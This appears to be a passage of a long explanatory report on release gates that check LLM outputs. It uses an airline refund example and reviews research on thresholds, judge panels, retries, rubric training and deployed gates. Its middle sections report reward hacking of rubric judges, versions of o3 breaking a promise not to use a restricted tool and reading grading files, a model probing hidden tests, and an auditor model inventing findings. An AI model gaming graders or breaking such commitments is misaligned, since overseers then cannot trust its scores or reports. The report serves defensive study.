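Withholding answers helps only if the system withholds the incorrect ones. On voting questions asked in both English and Spanish, the chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer 14 percent of the time in English and 32 percent in Spanish. The English rate, which comes from a different sample, is above the 12 percent minimum, but the chatbots still gave many incorrect answers.

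### When an average hides a problem

A system can meet its overall error target and still serve some customers badly. Suppose the airline releases 900 replies about single tickets, 9 of them wrong, and 100 about group bookings, 30 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 3.9 percent, which meets a target of 5 percent, but 30 percent of the replies about group bookings are wrong.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) studies a related problem in which a system returns a set of answers, at least one of which should be correct. With a single threshold, the sets for hard prompts too often lacked a correct answer, while those for easy prompts were larger than necessary. The paper's method learns a threshold that varies with prompt features such as difficulty. In a simulation with ten difficulty levels, the method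 stayed close to the target at every level.

A guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without further assumptions, so the developer has to choose which features or groups matter. The airline could set separate thresholds for single tickets and group bookings, but it would need enough labelled replies for each.

### When the requests change

The ceiling applies only if new requests resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the airline raises its fee to 60 euros per ticket but forgets to update the checklist. The gate will then pass replies with the old fee and block correct ones, regardless of the error rate the airline certified earlier.

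Kotte tested the effect of a large change in the data by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for instance moving from one set of trivia questions to a harder one. The target was an error rate of 10 percent, and 14 of the 16 transfers exceeded it. The models' base error rates on the new data were between 40 and 84 percent, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of the answers in the easiest case and at least four fifths in the hardest.

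These changes were severe, but milder ones also caused problems. When Kotte split datasets by order to imitate gradual change, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each released answer missed it in only one.

On the 16 severe transfers, the adjusting method did no better than a fixed threshold at any of seven adjustment speeds. These results need some caution because the paper's update formula lowers the threshold after errors, which would release more answers instead of fewer. The formula may simply contain a mistake.

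A separate proof shows that no method that releases any answers can guarantee the target under every possible change when the system gets feedback only on whether its released answers were right. The system has no evidence about the kinds of answer it withholds, so it can't detect when they have become safe to release or whether conditions have changed again.

A monitor that also received the correct verdicts on withheld answers did not break the target on any of the 16 transfers. It withheld answers whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. In easier settings, where the target was achievable, it released 65 to 97 percent of answers. To provide this kind of feedback, the airline would need employees to check the drafts the gate withheld as well as the replies it sent. Checking every draft would defeat the purpose of the gate, and checking a random sample would provide less evidence than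 Kotte's monitor had.

### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A judge may be unsure because it lacks a fact, and looking up the fact can take less work than handing the case to a person. For example, a judge can't tell from memory that a county moved a polling place last month, but it may find this on the county's website.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests a system that does this for factual questions. A judge first decides from memory whether an answer is right. The system accepts the verdict if the judge's uncertainty, calculated from the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false", is below a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, shows the judge the top three results and asks again. If the uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the system abstains.

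The researchers used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Two models wrote answers, and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters assessed them. The researchers chose the two thresholds using half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits.

Searching greatly increased the number of verdicts the system could accept. With up to 20 percent of accepted verdicts allowed to be wrong, Qwen3-8B could judge 7 percent of another copy's answers to the Natural Questions dataset from memory, and 82 percent when it could search. But this depended heavily on the lenient target:

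| Wrong verdicts allowed | Answers judged, with search |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 15% | 24% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 25% | 100% |

At a 5 percent target, the system judged at most 21 percent of answers with any combination of judge, answer model and dataset. Searching made the judge less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases, perhaps because the pages were irrelevant or conflicting. The second threshold is meant to keep the system from accepting verdicts that became less certain after a search.

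The average share of wrong verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations. The formal proof covers only a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, while the main procedure searches for the pair that accepts the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this search.

When they repeated the web searches for two of the datasets three months later, on average more than half of the combined results appeared in only one of the two searches. The old thresholds still met their targets, but the questions were the same, so this was a much smaller change than Kotte's transfers.

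The main limitation of using this method as a release gate is that it controls how often the judge is wrong, not how often a bad draft is released. If 200 of 1,000 drafts are bad, a judge that passes every draft is wrong 20 percent of the time, so it meets a 20 percent limit on wrong verdicts while releasing all 200 bad drafts. The airline should instead calculate the error rate only among drafts the judge passes.

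The airline also has better sources than the web. When the judge's verdict on the refund is uncertain, the system could look up the booking and the current fee, then run the judge again with that information before involving an employee.

### Are two gates better than one?

A second gate can catch errors that the first one misses. If each gate misses 10 percent of bad drafts and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of bad drafts will get past both. As with votes among judges, a second gate helps less if it tends to miss the same drafts as the first.

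For two gates that each miss a share F of bad drafts, the share that both miss is

F² + ρF(1 − F),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. The table applies this to the 1,000 drafts, with both gates passing 90 percent of good drafts and the same correlation among their false rejections.

| Correlation | Bad drafts that pass both | Bad drafts released | Good drafts released | Released replies that are bad |
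|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 648 | 0.3% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 9 | 676 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

The middle row uses a correlation of 0.39, the average between two judges' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). In that study, nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Approving refund replies is a different task, so the middle row is only an illustration. Even with this much correlation, a second gate would halve the airline's released error rate.

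Further judges add less and less. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. However many judges the panel had, it would never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People often disagreed about these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority views. But the panel also did no better than two independent judges on a test of choosing the better of two answers.

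Agreement among judges can be a useful signal for a gate even when a majority vote adds nothing. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and about 9 percent of those labels were wrong, compared with 28 percent of majority labels overall. A gate that accepted only unanimous labels would cut the error rate by about two thirds, but it would withhold 68 percent of items. A gate that withheld only wrong labels could achieve the same reduction by withholding 21 percent.

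Using different models makes errors less correlated but not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. At a correlation of 0.24, if two gates each miss 10 percent of bad drafts, about 3 percent of bad drafts would get past both.

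Models that answer questions also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting doesn't show which one.

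The airline will probably get more from two gates that use different evidence than from two judges that read the same draft. For example, code can calculate the refund from the booking while a judge checks whether the explanation makes sense. Both gates can still make the same error if one model wrote the tests for both and misinterpreted the policy.

The airline can measure the overlap by running both gates on the same 200 bad drafts and counting how many pass both. If the gates were independent, about two would pass. If nine pass, the second gate is much less useful than multiplying their pass rates would suggest. The airline can set an upper bound on the error rate without assuming independence by treating the pair as a single gate and using labelled replies that pass both.

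## Does a pass still mean anything after retries or training?

So far, the gate has checked each draft once, and the model that wrote it had not trained on the tests. Redrafting until a reply passes and training a model on test scores both select for replies that pass, including bad ones whose faults the tests miss. Error rates measured on first drafts may therefore no longer hold.

### Retrying until a draft passes

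Suppose a customer's question depends on a fare rule that the model has never seen, so every draft is wrong. The gate passes 10 percent of bad drafts. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it blocks five drafts in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With five attempts, a wrong reply therefore gets through about 41 percent of the time.

On an easier question, suppose nine drafts in ten are right, and the gate passes 90 percent of the right drafts and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Each attempt then has an 81 percent chance of releasing a right draft and a 1 percent chance of releasing a wrong one.

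| Attempts allowed | Hard question: wrong reply released | Easy question: right reply released | Easy question: wrong reply released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 27% | 98% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 99% | 1.2% |

On the easy question, one retry brings most of the benefit and more retries do almost no harm. Retrying the hard question only gives another wrong draft a chance to pass.

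The airline usually doesn't know which kind of question it has, but a failed draft is a clue. Suppose that on every attempt, the model gets the same 200 of 1,000 requests wrong and the other 800 right. The next table shows what the gate releases at each attempt.

| Attempt | Wrong replies released | Right replies released | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Second | 18 | 72 | 20% |
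| Third | 16 | 7 | 69% |

Most of the requests left after two failed attempts are ones the model cannot answer. After five attempts, 82 of the 882 released replies (9.3 percent) are wrong.

If each draft instead had a 20 percent chance of being wrong regardless of the request, the share of passing drafts that are wrong would stay at 2.7 percent on every attempt. First drafts have the same error rate in both cases, so the airline needs to check second-attempt passes separately to tell which case applies. At the costs assumed earlier, an employee should review passing drafts once more than 5 percent of them are wrong, so second-attempt passes would need review in the first case but not in the second.

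A sensible limit is one retry, allowed only if the new draft has something the old one lacked, such as a fact from the booking. The system should also never keep rerunning an inconsistent judge on the same draft until the draft passes, because each run adds another chance of a false acceptance. If the airline wants to certify an error rate as Kotte did, its labelled replies must have gone through the same retries.

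The 41 percent figure is based on the assumption that every bad draft has the same chance of passing. If no checklist item covers the fault, the first bad draft may pass. Feedback can also raise the chance, because a model told which item failed may change the wording the judge flagged without correcting the mistake. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares training, selection among drafts and prompting as ways this problem can arise. It cites a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases in which exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from a clean baseline of 68.1 percent to 100 percent.

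### What training on checklists has gained

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For questions without an exact answer, the score can come from a rubric.

Li and colleagues used RubricHub to train models in two stages. They had several models answer each question and kept the highest-scoring answer if it was above a threshold. They then trained Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, to imitate 30,000 of these answers. In the second stage, they used rubric scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. Code checked rubric items such as word counts, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the rest.

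The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues ran the reinforcement stage separately for each subject area, so the scores in those rows come from different specialised models.

| Training | HealthBench (medical) | IFEval (instructions) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Arena-Hard V2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 49.5 | 38.8 | 5.2 |
| Selected answers only | 44.4 | 80.0 | 45.8 | 34.9 |
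| Reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 85.0 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Both | 69.3 | 92.6 | 58.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction training | 46.7 | 85.6 | 51.1 | 21.0 |

The trained model scored slightly higher on HealthBench than the much larger GPT-5, which scored 67.2. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics, much as the training did, so the trained model's score alone would be weak evidence of better answers. Its gain on GPQA-Diamond is stronger evidence, because those multiple-choice questions have known answers.

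Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had already used rubric scores as rewards in a method called Rubrics as Rewards. When Li and colleagues trained the same base model with those rubrics, it scored 47.7 on HealthBench. It scored 62.1 when they used rubrics from their own pipeline instead, so rubric quality matters a great deal.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders in training, reports that reversing the meaning of rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did much less harm. This fits the earlier result that training on an imperfect answer key can still help, though less than training on a better one.

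Checklists can also make good rewards without being the most accurate judges. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that separate checklist items work better in training than a reward model's single score. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but produced better models when used as a reward.

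### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the model's answers against the same rubrics.

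When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the scores it gave kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that GPT-4o-mini had begun to credit since the previous check. Early in the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39 percent of these new credits, weighted by importance. By the end, they rejected 65 percent, so most of the apparent progress was false. In science, the rate rose from 63 to 75 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward.

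HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

More than a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of an item, which is another reason to limit each item to one requirement. The training judge also gave credit when an answer only implied what an item required or was merely on the right topic. The mix of errors barely changed during training, but the model produced more answers that triggered them.

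A better judge cannot make up for requirements missing from the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* reports that after a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judges that saw no rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Li and colleagues also used RubricHub but saw large gains. This may be because their base models had not learned to follow instructions, and so had much more room to improve than Mahmoud and colleagues' model, which already had. Li and colleagues' chat score is not conclusive either, because graders of whole answers can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* describes another trained model that won 89.6 percent of comparisons in Arena-Hard's creative writing section with outputs that fooled even the stronger judge used to check the training.

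*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a sharper split in clinical consultations. Training raised the model's coverage score by 5 points but lowered its appropriateness score by 28, to less than half its starting level. The drop showed up only on criteria that the researchers had left out of training. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in nearly all.

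A total score can hide such losses even when the rubric covers the quality that gets worse. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some component scores fell as the total rose, partly because models favoured qualities with many items. If the refund checklist had six items about completeness and one about brevity, a long reply could gain more on completeness than it lost on brevity.

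The judges that found these declines were also models, so their biases might have affected the results. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a constant bias would make a judge's scores too high or too low throughout, but would not make them fall while the training score rises. In their medical run, scores from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores rose to 72 percent. Their argument does not rule out a judge whose errors change as the answers change.

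### What does the model learn to aim for?

A model can score well because it has learned the task, or because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader.

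Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its coding task.

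Højmark and colleagues ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on the documents' description of the grader than the early version's did.

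The preference for the grader also tended to grow in 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, reports a similar result for honesty in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

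These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the released model. The effect also may not generalize to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect.

More varied training might make the problem worse. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on both refund checklists and programming tasks, while a habit that satisfies refund checklists is useless for programming. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis based on a simplified mathematical model, in which reasoning about reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if such reasoning is rare at first. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework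 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They want to use such measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Changing tests, separate tests and human checks

Yang and colleagues tried changing the tests during training by randomly removing about 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's items at each step. They scored every answer to a prompt on the same remaining items so that the scores were comparable. With this method, a model benefits less from relying on one item that is easy to satisfy.

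On science questions, removing test items reduced the decline in the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model but did not prevent it. The score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no items removed, 18.0 points with 30 percent removed, and 16.4 points with 50 percent removed.

Duplicate items weaken the method. If two items both require the 140-euro refund and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also removed similar items together, which improved the stronger judge's scores further. But changing items might also favour models that work out what any grader rewards, if the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* applies to this kind of variety.

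Hidden tests help only if the model can't find them. Højmark and colleagues report that some versions of o3 searched for or read grading files in up to a third of runs on certain tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In a retry loop, any item the system returns as feedback is no longer hidden. The airline could use some items for feedback and reserve others for the final decision. If a redraft failed a reserved item, an employee would take over.

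The evidence for separate training and release tests is stronger. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, criteria left out of training revealed damage that the training score did not show. The release judge should also come from a different model family, because a judge from the same family as the training judge detected a smaller loss. On nearly half of the physicians' criteria, that judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, up from about a quarter before training.

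A different judge can also help during training. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) added a second judge that assessed each answer without the rubric, and gave less weight to rewards that seemed unreliable based on the two judges' scores. A third judge, not used in training, scored the resulting model 0.317, compared with 0.271 for a model trained the ordinary way. On 22 percent of all rubric items with positive weights, the training judge still gave credit and the third judge did not, down from 25 percent.

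Another option is to have the judge compare answers. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the model learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. This happened less when they rewarded an investigation for doing better than another one of the same model. Comparison helps more in training than at release, when there may be only one draft.

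Developers can also repair the rubric's faults before training, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes. Or they can stop training before the answers get worse, but they can't tell when to stop from the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method needs no outside judge, though it may miss faults the rubric doesn't cover.

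There is less direct evidence for human spot checks, but they can reveal faults that no checklist item covers. If 5 percent of released replies share a fault, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. For a fault in 1 percent of replies, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The airline should check a larger share of the replies that passed on a second attempt, because errors are likely to be more common among them.

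It should also have people label new drafts after each round of training to measure what share of the bad ones pass. If that share grows from 10 to 20 percent while a fifth of drafts are still bad, the error rate among released replies rises from 2.7 to 5.3 percent, even with the same checklist.

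## How have release gates performed in experiments and in use?

Researchers have tested complete gates on written explanations, legal answers and the actions of customer-service agents. Utah uses doctors as a gate for real prescriptions written by AI. The gates in the experiments mostly reduced the errors they targeted, but they also blocked good work, sometimes a lot of it.

### Showing only the claims that pass

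In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information that its chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, cites this case as a reason to check what a model writes against the data behind it. In Gupta's experiment, a conventional program picks the best one to three credit cards for a person's spending, and a language model explains the choice. For each claim, the model also lists the evidence, names and numbers that the claim relies on. Code then applies four checks to these lists:

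1. The evidence exists in the program's output.
2. Every name, such as the name of a card, appears in that output.
3. Every number matches a number in the output character for character.
4. The evidence is of the right type. For example, a claim that one card beats another for restaurant spending must cite the record of which card wins in that category.

If a claim fails, the model receives the error and can try once to repair the claim. The user sees only the claims that pass all four checks. The table shows the results for 150 explanations by each model.

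| Model | Claims passing before repair | Claims passing after repair | Passing claims per explanation before repair | Passing claims per explanation after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

Repair cut GPT-4o-mini's number errors from 388 to 97 but was much less effective against evidence of the wrong type. After repair, 841 of Claude's claims still failed the fourth check, and only one of them failed any other check. A second repair made no clear difference.

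The pass rate rose for all three models, but Llama and Claude had fewer passing claims per explanation because they made fewer claims overall.

Many of the rejected claims may have been true. Three people reviewed 25 claims, and in four cases all three accepted numbers that the code had rejected, mainly because the code treated "2400.0" and "2400.00" as different. The code also passed a claim that all three people rejected. It checks only what the model lists about a claim, and the model had left the lists for that one empty.

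Deleting failed claims can also make a reply misleading. Suppose the airline's model writes "Your tickets cost 240 euros, which we will refund" and "We deduct fees of 100 euros from this amount." If the gate deletes the second sentence because the model listed the number as "100.0", the customer sees only a promise to refund 240 euros. A gate for the refund reply should therefore block the whole draft when an essential sentence fails.

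After repair, the gate left no claims in 24.7 percent of GPT-4o-mini's explanations, compared with 1.3 percent of Claude's. Gupta suggests requiring a minimum number of claims, falling back on a fixed template, or using a stronger model.

### A calibrated threshold for legal answers

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, built a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer, and both can cite only passages that the system has already retrieved. Each claim then gets a trust score of

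0.35V + 0.25F + 0.20P + 0.20C.

V is the share of cited passages that were among those retrieved, and F is the share of quotations that match the law word for word. P is a score for how the system found the passages, and C is the agent's own confidence.

The system accepts claims that score above a threshold. The researchers calibrated this threshold on labelled claims, with a target false-acceptance rate of 10 percent. They compared this method with asking a model directly whether to trust each claim.

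| | Calibrated threshold | Model's direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 8.1% | 14.7% |
| Answers released | 99.0% | 97.6% |

The threshold was safer and did not withhold more answers. But the system releases an answer if it accepts at least one claim, so the release rate doesn't show how many answers were complete. The full system accepted 87.6 percent of claims, so it mostly removed individual claims and rarely withheld whole answers.

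The guarantee is also weaker than the ceilings Kotte certified, because it limits only the average false-acceptance rate. The labelled claims came from part of the same 500-question benchmark that most of the other experiments used in full. If the comparison also used all 500 questions, the threshold was set and tested on some of the same questions, which would make the 8.1 percent figure look better than it should.

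The system has two other checks, one to confirm that each quotation exists and one to find missing evidence and contradictions. With neither check, 44.1 percent of citations were faulty. The quotation check alone reduced this to 15.8 percent, the evidence check alone to 8.8 percent, and both together to 0.9 percent. This supports the earlier point that two gates help most when they test for different problems.

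But accurate citations don't guarantee a correct answer, as Faria and colleagues acknowledge. A refund reply could quote "50 euros per ticket" word for word and still deduct only one fee.

### Checking an action before it happens

An action is easier to specify than prose. A request to cancel a booking names a function and a booking number, so code can look up the fare and the time of purchase before the cancellation goes through, without having to interpret a promise written in prose.

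Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such checks on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent has a written policy, but the booking functions do not enforce it and will carry out forbidden changes. In 78 percent of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final booking data were wrong and no function had reported an error.

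The researchers wrote four coded checks that test whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the allowance, whether the number of passengers would change, and whether the agent has read a record before editing it. When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With the checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8.0 to 26.0 percent.

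In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The checks are code that reads the booking record, so they don't depend on whether the model accepts the lie. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them.

Reddy and colleagues then examined whether each block was right, meaning that the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action. They included a fifth check, for basic-economy tickets, that was not in the main experiment.

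| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Record read before editing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

The baggage check was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, even though it was one of the four checks that raised the overall success rate. When the researchers removed each of the five checks in turn, the success rate fell only without the cancellation check. An airline should audit each check separately, because the good overall result hid the baggage check's errors.

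GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. The model did worse on three of the tasks where checks intervened. Blocking a bad action doesn't guarantee that the agent finds a good one. On one task, the same check repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts.

The gains also depend on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks chosen because they often led to forbidden actions, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. On eight retail tasks, where the functions already reject many forbidden changes, the checks made no significant difference. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks from the airline policy and tested them on one set of tasks, so the checks might work less well on new tasks.

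### Coded rules or a model as verifier?

Writing checks by hand takes time, but a model can write them from the policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn written policies into coded rules and found that many of the rules could not work. For example, a retail policy required agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model wrote a rule that blocked every function until the customer was authenticated, including the two that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued.

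Their system finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of available functions and the inputs each one accepts. In a test without these comparisons, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run as written but misstate the policy it came from. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught this by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without rules had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. Replaying existing recordings is much like testing a checklist on known-correct probes.

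The finished rules sharply reduced policy violations by an agent based on the open model Gemma 4. The share of its changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on the τ²-bench airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on the retail tasks. The starting figures are lower, at 36.8 and 13.6 percent, if one "yes" from the customer can approve several changes.

The airline agent also made a third as many changes with the rules as without them. It still completed more tasks, 47.6 percent compared with 39.2 percent, although this difference could be due to chance.

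Some blocks were mistakes. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows an upgrade to a better cabin on the same flights, and one rule blocked both. The researchers' hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. They found it by having a model review individual blocks and checking its objections against the records.

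Yu and colleagues also compared their rules with a model that reads the whole conversation before each change and decides whether to allow it. They built this verifier themselves, following the published PolicyGuard method. The table covers 250 airline conversations for each method.

| | Coded rules | Model as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks with five successes in five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
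| Model calls for checking | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |

Neither difference in success is statistically significant. The verifier made conversations 74 percent longer, while the coded rules took about 3 microseconds per decision. The verifier's performance also depended heavily on the model used. When a locally run model served as the verifier, only 16 percent of tasks succeeded in all five attempts, significantly fewer than with the rules.

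Coded rules are the better choice when the policy and booking data are enough to answer a question, but they can't determine whether a customer's circumstances deserve an exception.

Strict rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. In a security test, attackers hid instructions in messages that an agent read during its tasks. Tightening one rule reduced the number of attacks that led to a harmful action from 15 in 105 to none. It also cut the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack from 57.1 to 14.3 percent.

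### What a gate costs to run

Coded checks take negligible time to run. Gupta's code checks an explanation with 14 claims in about 9 microseconds. Nearly all the expense comes from running the model, which costs an estimated 0.1 cents per explanation with GPT-4o-mini and 5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, including one repair.

Gates that use several model calls are much slower. LabourCrew averages 24.3 seconds per question, ranging from about 20 seconds for simple facts to 31 for hypothetical cases. That would be fine for the airline's emails but slow for a live chat.

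A check that misses most errors is of little use, even if it costs little to run. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. The model rejected only 1 of 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

If the airline's judge performed this way on 100 drafts, it would pass 92, of which 38 (41 percent) would be wrong. That is far above the 5 percent at which a review becomes worthwhile, so an employee would have to review all 92, and the judge would save almost no work.

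Exact checking worked much better in the same experiment. When a conventional program checked GPT-4's plans and returned the errors, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

### Doctors as the gate

There are few published measurements of release gates in everyday use. Some of the most detailed come from Utah, which lets companies test AI systems that prescribe medicine, under rules the companies agree on with the state.

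In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app analyses photographs of the patient's face and asks about their medical history. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor. For everyone else, human checking loosens in three stages, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, also describes:

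- A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards.
- After that, physicians review only a sample of cases.

Only the first stage is a release gate run by people. From the 101st prescription on, a physician can correct a mistake but can't stop it from reaching the patient.

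The first 100 prescriptions also provide limited evidence. Even if physicians approved all of them unchanged, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of such prescriptions that need changing would be 2.3 percent, with 90 percent confidence. After 500 flawless prescriptions, the limit would be 0.5 percent. Rare errors are harder to rule out, since an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases.

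An earlier Utah pilot has already produced results. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and that physicians review its output for the first 250 patients.

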